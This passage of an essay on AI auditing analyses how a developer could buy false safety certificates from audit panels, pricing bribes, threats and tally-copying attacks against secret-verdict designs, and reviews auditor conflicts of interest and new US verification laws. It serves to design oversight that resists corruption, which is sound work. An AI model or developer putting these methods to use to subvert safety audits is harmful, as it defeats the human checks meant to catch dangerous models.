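These figures assume that Ada's colleagues make independent mistakes, which is doubtful. Auditors of the same model may run the same tests, rely on the same documents from the developer and miss the same problems. In the extreme case, the evidence misleads Ben and Carla together 20% of the time, and otherwise both see that the model should fail. Each still has an error rate of 20%, but they never disagree. If only the majority is public, δ falls from 0.32 to 0, because Ada is never pivotal. If the count is public, δ rises from 0.64 to 1, because her colleagues contribute either no passes or two, so the count is odd only if she passed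 the model. If their verdicts are independent half the time and move together the other half, δ is 0.16 when only the majority is public and 0.72 when the count is.

Shared mistakes are a problem even under the majority rule. A panel of three honest auditors who make independent errors would wrongly pass this model about 10% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, that rises to 20% without any bribery.

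The developer may also know more than the average error rate. Suppose honest auditors wrongly pass 5% of failing models when the evidence is clear and 35% when it is unclear, and the two situations are equally common, so the average is still 20%. A developer that has watched the tests may know which situation it is in. If it knows the evidence is clear, a published count gives it a δ of 0.90 instead of 0.64.

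Voting researchers have had similar problems with unrealistic assumptions about behaviour. Loki, a 2024 voting protocol, lets voters replace votes they cast under coercion. Qiao and colleagues found two attacks on it, which they trace partly to a definition that didn't properly model when and how often people vote. An attacker could exploit predictable voting habits, and the researchers used data from Estonian elections to support one of the attacks. Working out a panel's δ would require similar data on how often auditors disagree, rather than an invented error rate.

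### Several bribed auditors

The majority rule protects Ada best when her verdict is unlikely to change the result, but then the developer also has little to gain from bribing her. A developer that needs two passes out of three will try to bribe two auditors.

Suppose that Ben has taken a bribe and will certainly obey. The developer can count on his pass, so Ada is now pivotal unless Carla wrongly passes the model. Under the majority rule, δ for Ada jumps from 0.32 to 0.8. More generally, if $b$ of her colleagues are bribed and obedient, with $b$ no larger than $m$, she is pivotal when exactly $m-b$ of the honest ones pass the model:

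$$\delta=\binom{2m-b}{m-b}\,0.2^{m-b}\,0.8^m$$

In a panel of five, one obedient colleague raises δ from 0.154 to 0.384, and two raise it to 0.64. If Ada and Ben both secretly defy the developer, it learns from the fail that at least one of them broke the agreement, but each can blame the other.

A corrupt auditor can also expose a colleague's verdict by copying it. In *Vote-Independence*, Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech discuss an attack on Helios, an internet voting system, in which one voter copies another's ballot. They show that even coercion-resistant protocols can be open to such attacks. The toy panel is vulnerable if its tallier posts each entry as it arrives. Carla waits for Ada's encrypted entry to appear and submits a copy as her own verdict, without knowing what it contains. The tallier re-encrypts it, so nobody notices the duplicate. Ada and Carla now contribute either no passes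 or two, and Ben contributes at most one, so a count of two or three proves that Ada passed the model, and a count of zero or one proves that she failed it. To prevent this, the tallier could post nothing until he has all three verdicts, or require each auditor to prove that she knows what her own message contains.

Dreier and colleagues prove that if a voting protocol is correct and modular, resistance for one coerced voter implies resistance for many. This holds for both receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance, and it could save the work of analysing every possible group of bribed auditors. A protocol is correct if the same votes always produce the same result. It is modular if an election can be split into separate one-voter elections that together look the same to an attacker as the original, and if elections can also be joined into a larger one. The proof splits an election with many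 coerced voters into pieces with at most one coerced voter each, applies the single-voter result to every piece, and joins the pieces again.

Modularity excludes defences that work only once. Dreier and colleagues imagine a protocol in which an honest official prepares one spare ballot that a coerced voter can claim as hers. If two voters claim it, the coercer knows someone is lying. In the auditing equivalent, the panel would keep a single decoy "pass" entry for a bribed auditor to show the developer.

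They apply the theorem to Okamoto's voting protocol and conclude that it stays receipt-free when several voters are under attack. Küsters and Truderung also use Okamoto's protocol, as their example of one that fails when two voters are coerced. The two results are consistent because Küsters and Truderung's coercer also gives orders during the vote.

A panel that publishes only its majority isn't modular, since three one-auditor panels would publish three results instead of one. The theorem therefore can't extend protection from Ada to Ada and Ben. No other theorem could protect them both on a panel of three, because the panel passes the model if both obey the developer and doesn't if both defy the developer. Publishing the count doesn't protect them either, because at least two honest auditors must wrongly pass the model to hide two defiant ones completely, and only Carla is left. In a panel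 of nine, at least two of the other seven would have to do so, which has a probability of about 0.42 at the 20% error rate.

Dreier and colleagues also assume that in any election with more than one voter, at least one is free of coercion. That is easy to accept for an electorate, but a developer can try to bribe a whole panel of three auditors with only three offers. If all three accept, the developer expects three passes, and a published count shows whether everyone obeyed. Publishing only the majority result could hide a single defector, but only because the other two votes had already given the developer its false certificate.

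## Paying for the result instead of the individual verdict

A developer that wants a false certificate has little reason to care which auditors supply it. It can promise to pay Ada only if the panel passes the model. The developer needs no receipt for such a result-contingent payment, so a panel could satisfy every condition borrowed from voting and still be open to this deal. Secrecy does affect the deal's cost, which is easy to calculate for small panels.

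### The price of one auditor

Let $c$ be the cost of a false pass, the smallest sum for which Ada would knowingly pass a failing model if the developer could watch her do it. It covers both her conscience and her fear of exposure. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the certificate appears if she passes the model, and $p_0$ the chance if she fails it. If the developer promises her $b$ when it appears, complying raises her expected payment from $p_0b$ to $p_1b$. A risk-neutral auditor, who cares only about averages, complies when

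$$b(p_1-p_0)\ge c$$

The calculations for auditors from here on are new derivations. They assume that an auditor offered a bribe knows the model should fail, that honest auditors make independent mistakes at a rate everyone knows, and that the developer keeps its promises.

In the earlier panel of three, which publishes only its majority verdict, each auditor has an error rate of 20%. If Ada passes the model, the certificate appears unless Ben and Carla both fail it, so $p_1=1-0.8^2=0.36$. If she fails it, the certificate appears only if both of them pass it by mistake, so $p_0=0.2^2=0.04$. The difference is 0.32, which is also the δ of this panel, so the developer has to promise $c/0.32=3.125c$.

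It pays only when the certificate appears, so it expects to pay $0.36\times3.125c=1.125c$. If it could see Ada's verdict, it would pay $c$ for the same 36% chance of a certificate. Hiding the verdict therefore adds only an eighth to the expected cost. The extra $0.125c$ is what Ada could expect to receive if she accepted the offer and failed the model anyway, since she would still have a 4% chance of collecting $3.125c$.

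In general, the expected outlay is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1-p_0}\,c=\frac{c}{1-p_0/p_1}$$

so it depends on the ratio of the two chances, while δ is their difference. A small δ does force the developer to promise a lot. If no payment can exceed $M$, compliance can add at most $M\delta$ to Ada's expected pay, so $M$ must be at least $c/\delta$. But a large promise that seldom falls due can be cheap. If the error rate is 5%, δ falls to 0.095 and the promise rises to about $10.5c$, yet the expected outlay is only $1.03c$.

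Risk aversion would raise these prices, because Ada is certain to bear the cost of a false pass and will probably get nothing in return. The developer may also want better odds than 36%, since an unbribed panel would pass the model by mistake 10.4% of the time.

### The price of a certain certificate

Now suppose the developer makes the same offer to Ada and Ben. If both comply, the certificate is certain to be issued. If Ada defects while Ben complies, it is issued only if Carla makes a mistake, which has a probability of 0.2. Ada's compliance therefore raises the chance of payment by 0.8, so the developer must promise her $c/0.8=1.25c$. It must promise Ben the same, for a total of $2.5c$, compared with $2c$ if it could see their verdicts.

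Bribing this way costs less when the honest auditor is more accurate. If Carla's error rate is $e$, the total is $2c/(1-e)$, which falls to about $2.1c$ when $e$ is 5%. The more reliably Carla fails the model, the more likely a broken promise by Ada or Ben is to show in the result. A developer could even lower the price by showing Carla convincing evidence that its own model is dangerous.

Larger panels resist bribery much better. In a panel of $2m+1$ auditors, the developer must bribe $m+1$ to be certain of a pass. Each bribed auditor's vote is decisive only if all $m$ honest auditors fail the model, so each needs a bribe of $c/0.8^m$.

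| Auditors | Number bribed | Total if only the majority is public | Total if verdicts are visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5c | 2c |
| 5 | 3 | 4.7c | 3c |
| 7 | 4 | 7.8c | 4c |
| 9 | 5 | 12.2c | 5c |

Most of the extra protection in larger panels comes from assuming that auditors make mistakes independently. If honest auditors all err together 20% of the time, the price for a panel of nine drops from $12.2c$ to $6.25c$.

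### Why Ada has to trust Ben

The price of $2.5c$ also assumes that Ada and Ben each expect the other to comply. Suppose Ada expects Ben to take the offer but fail the model anyway. If she passes it, she bears the cost $c$ for a 20% chance of collecting $1.25c$, which is worth $0.25c$, so she does better by failing it too. Ben can reason in the same way. There is therefore a second equilibrium, in which both fail the model, the developer pays nothing, and neither auditor would gain by changing course alone.

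The developer can reduce this risk by paying more. If it offers each auditor $2c$, Ada complies when she thinks Ben is at least 50% likely to comply. To rule out both auditors refusing, the developer could offer Ada slightly more than $5c$, which makes compliance worthwhile for her even if Ben refuses, and tell Ben about the offer. Ben can then count on Ada to comply, so slightly more than $1.25c$ is enough for him. The total is about $6.25c$, two and a half times the price when the auditors trust each other.

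Offering all three auditors the same deal is worse. If Ada expects Ben and Carla to comply, she expects the certificate to appear and the bribe to be paid whatever she does, so she would rather fail the model honestly. No bribe is large enough to change this, so the three of them can't all comply in equilibrium. Two could comply while the third got paid for an honest verdict, but they would have to work out which two. If each expects the others to refuse, they all refuse, however large the bribe.

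When votes are visible, a member who thinks her vote probably won't matter will accept a smaller bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider a committee of three whose members each suffer a private loss, somewhere between 0 and 1, if a proposal passes. The buyer pays for individual votes and wants the proposal to pass in every equilibrium. Bribing two members costs 2 in total, because each might have the maximum loss. Bribing all three costs only slightly more than 8/9 in total, because a member who expects the others to vote yes accepts less for her own vote. If votes were secret and the buyer paid for the result, a bribe would not work on a member with that expectation.

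An earlier version of the paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who according to testimony tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A developer that pays for results would have to claim less. It should tell Ada that Ben has agreed, but if she believes that Carla has agreed too, she will fail the model and still expect to be paid.

### Unanimity rules and published counts

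Under a unanimity rule, the panel passes a model only if all three auditors do. The developer can now bribe everyone. If Ada expects the others to comply, she expects the certificate to appear exactly when she passes the model, so the result reveals her verdict. A promise of $c$ to each auditor is enough, for a total of $3c$.

That is more than the $2.5c$ for a majority panel, because the developer has to bribe one more auditor, and this outweighs what it saves by being able to check perfectly whether each one complied. Unanimity also cuts the chance of an accidental false certificate from 10.4% to 0.8%. But it lets one mistaken auditor block a safe model. If honest auditors wrongly fail safe models 20% of the time, a panel of three blocks about 49% of them under unanimity and 10% under majority rule.

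Publishing the count gives the developer the same check without requiring a third pass. The developer can promise each auditor $c$ if the count is 3–0, again for $3c$, but it is cheaper to bribe only Ada and Ben, promising each of them $5c$ if the count is 3–0. When both comply, the model is certain to pass, and the count is 3–0 only if Carla also passes it by mistake, which happens 20% of the time. Each therefore expects $0.2\times5c=c$, and an auditor who defects gets nothing. The developer expects to pay $2c$, the same as if it could see every verdict.

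This trick works less well with large panels. In a panel of nine, the count is unanimous only if all four honest auditors make mistakes, so the developer would have to promise $625c$ to each of the five it bribed. Few auditors would believe that promise. The developer could instead promise all nine auditors $c$ each for a 9–0 result, which costs $9c$, still less than the $12.2c$ it would pay if the panel hid its count.

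### Bribes that cost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that visible votes can be far more dangerous than these figures suggest. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority on a proposal that would harm each member by an amount $h$. An outsider promises each member a penny for voting yes, plus $h$ if that vote is decisive. A member whose vote isn't decisive gains a penny by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive is also fully compensated for the harm. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays only three pennies to get the proposal through.

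The outsider has to see the individual votes to make this offer. Dal Bó proves that an outsider who sees only the committee's decision must spend about $2h$. Secrecy therefore raises the price from almost nothing to the full compensation of two members, a much larger effect than the rise from $2c$ to $2.5c$ for the panel.

The results differ because these committee members care only about the outcome. They lose nothing by voting yes unless the proposal passes, so they don't have to trust each other. Ada has to trust Ben because she loses $c$ for passing the model even if her colleagues fail it.

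Dal Bó also considers members who have both kinds of cost. If votes are visible, the outsider pays the smaller of $2(h+c)$ and $3c$. If votes are secret, constituents can't tell who was responsible, so they punish the whole committee when a bad proposal passes, and the outsider pays $2(h+c)$. Suppose $h$ is \$1 million and $c$ is \$500,000. Bribing the committee costs \$1.5 million if votes are visible and \$3 million if they are secret. If $c$ is \$3 million instead, it costs \$8 million either way. Secret verdicts therefore protect most against bribery when auditors worry more about a dangerous release than about their own reputations.

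In an earlier working paper, Dal Bó found that an outsider who sees only the totals can sometimes pay almost nothing too. The scheme is complicated and depends on everyone knowing the offers. An outsider would have to advertise its bribes to rig a national election, but could inform three auditors with three phone calls.

### Making the bribe unprofitable

Economists who study auditing usually start from the money rather than from what the briber can see. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) describes an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, while the employer sees only that the parts arrive.

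If the employer can see every payment, it can give the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. But if the worker can pay the supervisor secretly, the two do best by hiding the faults and sharing the reward. In this extreme example the supervisor is useless, so the employer wouldn't hire one. A fixed fee for an AI auditor has the same weakness, because it gives her no reason to favour either verdict and only $c$ deters her from taking a bribe.

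The remedy is to make the deal unprofitable. Let $G$ be the developer's gain from a false certificate and $R$ the extra amount that somebody else, such as a regulator, pays the auditor for a justified fail. She loses $R+c$ by hiding the evidence, and the developer will pay at most $G$. No bribe can satisfy both of them if

$$R+c\ge G$$

An arrangement that meets a condition like this is collusion-proof: the developer has no offer worth making, even if it can see everything the auditor does. Collusion-proofness and indistinguishability don't imply each other. Under indistinguishability, the developer can't tell what Ada did, but it may still be willing to spend $2.5c$.

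Collusion-proofness can be very expensive. *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) gives the example of a hotel developer who would gain £10 million from planning permission and an auditor who may find evidence that the hotel would harm wildlife. A regulator can prevent a bribe by paying the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence. If an AI release were worth \$1 billion, the equivalent reward for each justified fail would be around \$1 billion. A reward that large would also tempt auditors to fail models that are safe. Stapenhurst and Clausen assume for their main result that an auditor can destroy evidence but can't fabricate it, and an AI auditor who chooses her own tests has more freedom than that.

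Hiding the auditor's rewards from the developer can make collusion cheaper to prevent. In *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017), the employer varies the monitor's pay at random and keeps it secret from the person under investigation. If a monitor has a 50% chance of losing her wage if she lies, she will want more than \$50,000 to lie when her wage is \$100,000, and more than \$150,000 when it is \$300,000. A briber who doesn't know her wage has to overpay or risk a refusal. In a simple version of the model, this more than halves the cost of deterring crime under plausible assumptions. The scheme can backfire if monitors already differ in ways that the briber can't see.

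Stapenhurst and Clausen go further by giving both sides secrets, as in poker. The regulator privately gives the auditor and the developer each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports her evidence, they compare numbers, and whoever has a number at least twice the other's wins £10.1 million. Half the time nobody wins, so the regulator pays £5.05 million on average.

Now suppose the two players could hide the evidence and split the £10 million equally. Someone with a 1 would win the comparison half the time, which is worth £5.05 million, so they refuse the £5 million. The same is true of anyone above about 0.99. Someone with a 0.99 knows that only people with lower numbers would still agree to the split, and refuses for the same reason. This reasoning repeats for lower and lower numbers until nobody accepts. A refined version, in which the winning margin is also random, blocks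 every form of negotiation the paper considers, and the paper proves that no cheaper mechanism can do this. With more players the cost falls further, to $1/n$ of the gain from corruption for $n$ players, including the developer.

For an AI release worth \$1 billion, the two-player game would still pay out about \$500 million on average whenever the auditor reported evidence, and half of that would go to the developer that had failed the audit, which would probably be unpopular. The game may be more useful for what it shows about secrecy. It fails if the players can prove their numbers to each other, so the regulator must also give them fake numbers to show. Receipt-freeness here protects the auditor's incentives instead of her verdict. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest that methods from receipt-free voting could let the players do without a trusted dealer.

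### A definition based on price

Combining the two approaches suggests a definition: an audit protocol *resists bribes up to $B$* if securing a false certificate costs the briber at least $B$ under every payment rule based on what the briber can observe. This definition is also new.

To make it exact, fix a model that should fail, the auditors' costs and error rates, and the probability $q$ with which the developer wants its certificate. Let $O$ be everything the developer observes, including the published result and any secrets that auditors hand over. A payment rule $w$ promises each auditor $i$ a sum $w_i(O)\ge0$. Let $\sigma$ describe what all the auditors do. Then

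$$B=\min_{w,\sigma}\ E_\sigma\Big[\sum_i w_i(O)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ must be an equilibrium under $w$ and produce the false certificate with probability at least $q$.

If the developer wants to be certain of the certificate, $B$ is $c$ for a single auditor who signs her own report. For a panel of three, $B$ is $2c$ if the panel publishes the count, $2.5c$ if it publishes only the majority, and $3c$ under a unanimity rule. These figures assume that the auditors settle on the equilibrium the developer prefers, which is the cautious assumption for anyone designing a panel. Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume instead that committee members play the equilibrium worst for the buyer, which raises $B$ for the majority panel to about $6.25c$.

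The voting definitions supply $O$. Ada can hand over a great deal of material, and without the definitions it would be hard to say which parts the developer can use. If a probabilistic version of the result-based definition holds, her secrets add nothing to the published result, and an analyst only has to consider payments that depend on that result. In the first version of the toy protocol, Ada's random number was a receipt, so the developer could pay for individual verdicts and $B$ would fall to $2c$. The swap definition is too weak for this purpose because it allows a leaked count.

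Economics supplies the possible contracts, the auditors' beliefs and $c$. Those beliefs include what an auditor thinks the developer can see, which may be more than it really sees. Ascencio and Chang, in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that an offer to buy a vote can weaken a voter's confidence that her ballot is secret. If Ada and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that the developer can see their verdicts and will refuse to pay a defector, the price of bribing both falls from $2.5c$ to about $2.2c$, even if the panel's secrecy is perfect.

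The definition also covers payments that the coercion-resistance conditions leave out. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* models a buyer who pays lukewarm opponents to stay home, and finds that a secret ballot can increase vote-buying and may even make an election cheaper to buy. A developer could similarly pay Carla to withdraw. Suppose the panel continues with two members and needs both votes to pass the model. Ada and Ben are certain to be decisive, so paying them $c$ each is enough. The developer saves money if Carla will leave for less than $0.5c$. This is plausible, because claiming to be too busy is easier on the conscience than signing a false verdict.

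An auditor might also accept a smaller bribe to stop looking than to lie about a finding. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish bribes to misreport what a supervisor found from bribes to stop monitoring. An auditor who skips the hard tests can pass a dangerous model without ever learning that it is dangerous. The right $c$ is therefore the cost of the cheapest corrupt act that produces a pass, and nobody knows it for any real auditor. Multiples of $c$ are still useful for comparing panel designs, as long as the design doesn't change $c$ itself.

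Threats need separate treatment because $B$ can't measure a threat that costs the developer nothing. Suppose the developer threatens to harm Ada and Ben if the panel fails its model. Each will comply if the harm is at least $1.25c$ and they expect the other to comply. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) conclude that an authority facing such retaliation must blur its response to reports, so that the wrongdoer can't easily infer who said what.

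A panel could do this by refusing 10% of certificates at random. The developer would then have to punish obedient auditors one time in ten or leave defectors some hope of escaping punishment. Random refusals do little against bribes, because they reduce $p_1$ and $p_0$ in the same proportion. The developer promises a larger bribe, pays it less often and spends the same on average.

### Who enforces an illegal promise?

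All these prices depend on the developer actually paying. An auditor can't sue over an unpaid bribe, and once the certificate is public the developer has no immediate reason to pay. Paying in advance doesn't solve this, because Ada could keep the money and fail the model. If she expects the developer to cheat her, no promised bribe will influence her.

This objection is serious for a deal between strangers who will never meet again, but weaker when the developer expects to need more certificates. Suppose each false certificate is worth $10c$ to the developer and costs it $2.5c$ in bribes, for a profit of $7.5c$. If it cheats its auditors, no auditor will deal with it again. If the chance of another such opportunity after each audit is $d$, its expected future profit is $7.5c\times d/(1-d)$. Keeping its promise is worthwhile when this is at least the $2.5c$ it would save by cheating, which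 only requires $d$ to be at least 25%.

Dal Bó justifies the assumption that promises are reliable with the example of a corporation that faces a series of legislatures and wants a reputation for paying. The auditors don't need a reputation, because their payment depends on the published result. Tirole argues more generally that long relationships help people enforce secret deals, and sees this as one reason why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. Software might also hold the money and release it when the certificate appears, so neither side would have to trust the other.

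Stapenhurst and Clausen see repeated dealings as a possible loophole in their mechanism, since an auditor may give up a small gain now to seem agreeable later. They suggest assigning auditors at random so that the same auditor and firm rarely meet, but note that this is difficult when there are few auditors or only a few large firms. Frontier AI has both problems. A developer may not need to promise a bribe, because it can reward a favourable result with the next contract.

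## Fees, future work and jobs as payment without a bargain

When the next contract is the reward, the developer makes no offer, gives no instructions and checks nothing afterwards. Ada may still pass a model that should fail, because she can guess that a harsh report won't help her get hired again.

### Why the definitions miss this case

Verdict-receipt-freeness lets an auditor who has agreed to pass a model break that agreement safely. If an auditor has made no agreement and passes the model because she hopes for more work, she has no use for the deceptive process $A'$, but the procedure still satisfies the definition.

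An auditor may not even notice that she is favoring the developer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor believes her own verdict and might be insulted by a bribe. A protocol that lets her deceive the developer safely doesn't help, because she doesn't want to deceive anyone.

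A small calculation, which is a new derivation, shows what she stands to gain. Let $F$ be the profit she expects from the developer's future work, $\rho_p$ her chance of getting that work if she passes the model, and $\rho_f$ her chance if she fails it. With $c$ again the cost of a false pass, a self-interested auditor passes a failing model when

$$F(\rho_p-\rho_f)\ge c$$

Suppose the future work is worth \$2 million to the auditor, and she puts her chances of getting it at 90% if she passes the developer and 60% if she fails it. Passing the developer is worth \$600,000 more to her than failing it. The developer spends nothing extra, since it would have bought its next audit from someone anyway. The price-based definition misjudges this case too, because it would count the next fee as the cost of a bribe.

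Hiding individual verdicts would reduce the incentive. If Ada sat on the panel of three that publishes only its majority verdict, the developer could reward her only for the panel's result, which her verdict changes 32% of the time. A pass would be worth \$192,000 to her instead of \$600,000. But auditors such as METR sign their own reports, so they don't have this protection.

Some evidence from finance suggests that expected business affects judgement. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

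### The Gujarat experiment

Much stronger evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit report from a firm that they chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the report to both the plant and the state regulator.

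The safeguards looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly \$200 to \$300). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

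Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
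2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

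Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, which let the researchers measure false reporting in both groups. For suspended particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors under the old rules had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range low enough for a plant to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

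| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over backchecks | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors still cheated.

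The plants responded by polluting less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

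The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. Honest audits would probably need similar consequences to change what AI developers do.

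None of this required secrecy. Under both sets of rules, a plant received the full report and knew who had written it. Under the new rules, it could no longer choose its auditor, set the fee or dismiss an auditor who reported bad news.

### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced the new rules together because they considered the sample too small to test each one separately. The random choice of plants therefore shows only the rules' combined effect, though the timing still allows some finer distinctions.

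Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start, although they received no bonus for accuracy in the first year. Random assignment, central payment and backchecks therefore had some effect together. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, provided that nothing else changed for only one group at the same time.

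The evidence for backchecks alone is more tentative. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had recently checked one of the firms' clients, but not at plants under the new rules. The firms had long known that somebody might check their readings under the new rules, and perhaps now realised that somebody might also check them under the old rules.

The experiment didn't separately estimate the effects of random assignment and central payment, the parts that matter most for auditors' future work. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. Central payment without random assignment would still let plants shop for a lenient auditor. Backchecks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measurement. These arguments are plausible,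 but the experiment didn't test them.

The experiment ruled out the explanation that the new rules just attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Across the experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Choosing honest firms would have left much of the problem unsolved, because a firm's honesty depended on who had hired it.

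### The ties between AI auditors and developers

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it avoids one of the payments that corrupted the Gujarat audits. It relies mainly on donations, and cannot take them from employees of frontier AI companies. But it does use large amounts of free tokens from AI companies, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

A developer can still choose its auditor when the auditor refuses fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that third-party assessments of AI come from vendors that the companies select. METR has no fee to lose, but a company can decline to invite it back, and its deepest assessments depend on access that only the company can give. Anthropic invited METR in for the November assessment after METR had criticised its evidence in May, which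 is mildly reassuring but doesn't show what would happen after a report that called for stopping a release.

The main attempt at a common rule is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of evaluators, so the standard comes from some of the organisations it is supposed to govern. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

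Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. One checklist question covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who holds a job offer from the company, or who has just left the company, could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

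Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The example shows that the question is too narrow. METR did disclose more than the question required, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks comes from those published disclosures. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't change the incentives of the person who helped to write it.

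A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A former employee might be lenient towards old colleagues or might have left because of a quarrel, so it is hard to say which way the earlier job would bias a verdict. That is a reason to disclose it and let readers judge.

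A third example is an investment by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Such a tie could favour an undeserved fail rather than an undeserved pass. When writing medical guidelines, American heart associations handle the same problem by letting panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the relevant recommendations but not vote on them.

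The standard has a reasonable defence, since its full title refers only to "minimum operating conditions". Besides its specific questions, it also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which clearly covers a pending job offer. METR's own policy goes further by having staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* quotes this test with approval (Bak-Coleman, 2026). But a general duty leaves each evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict, and a specific question about job offers would be easy to add.

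Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the use of future access to influence current evaluations. Probably no disclosure rule can, because every auditor who hopes to return has the same interest in staying on good terms with the company. A statement disclosing that interest would appear in every report, so it would not help readers judge any particular one.

Many evaluators want more than disclosure. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on all frontier companies to admit independent evaluators. Its signatories, who number more than 200 according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), want embedded organisations to refuse "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings".

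That ban would cover the result-contingent bribes that a panel's secrecy can't prevent, as well as a job a company offers in return for a good report. It doesn't obviously cover a job or contract that an auditor merely hopes for, since no agreement makes the reward depend on her findings.

Other conditions in the letter address the problem more directly. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies, which on a plain reading would rule out Accenture's work for Anthropic. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including through funding arrangements that let them trust that unflattering findings won't end their funding. They present AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and concede that "far more work" is necessary. Many of the signatories work for organisations that would gain from more embedded evaluations, but the ban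 on other business would cost some evaluators money.

### Who would choose and pay under the new laws

Legislators have also been turning to private auditors. Under a popular model, the state sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify that developers meet those goals. Supporters argue that these organisations understand the technology better than any government agency, and that competition will keep their standards high and up to date.

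According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under these schemes. It discusses three in particular:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Unless it passes before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
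- Connecticut enacted a pilot lasting several years in spring 2026. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely.
- California's Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for verification organisations. AI Frontiers lists it as having failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which speaks for the bill's author, described the framework as voluntary.

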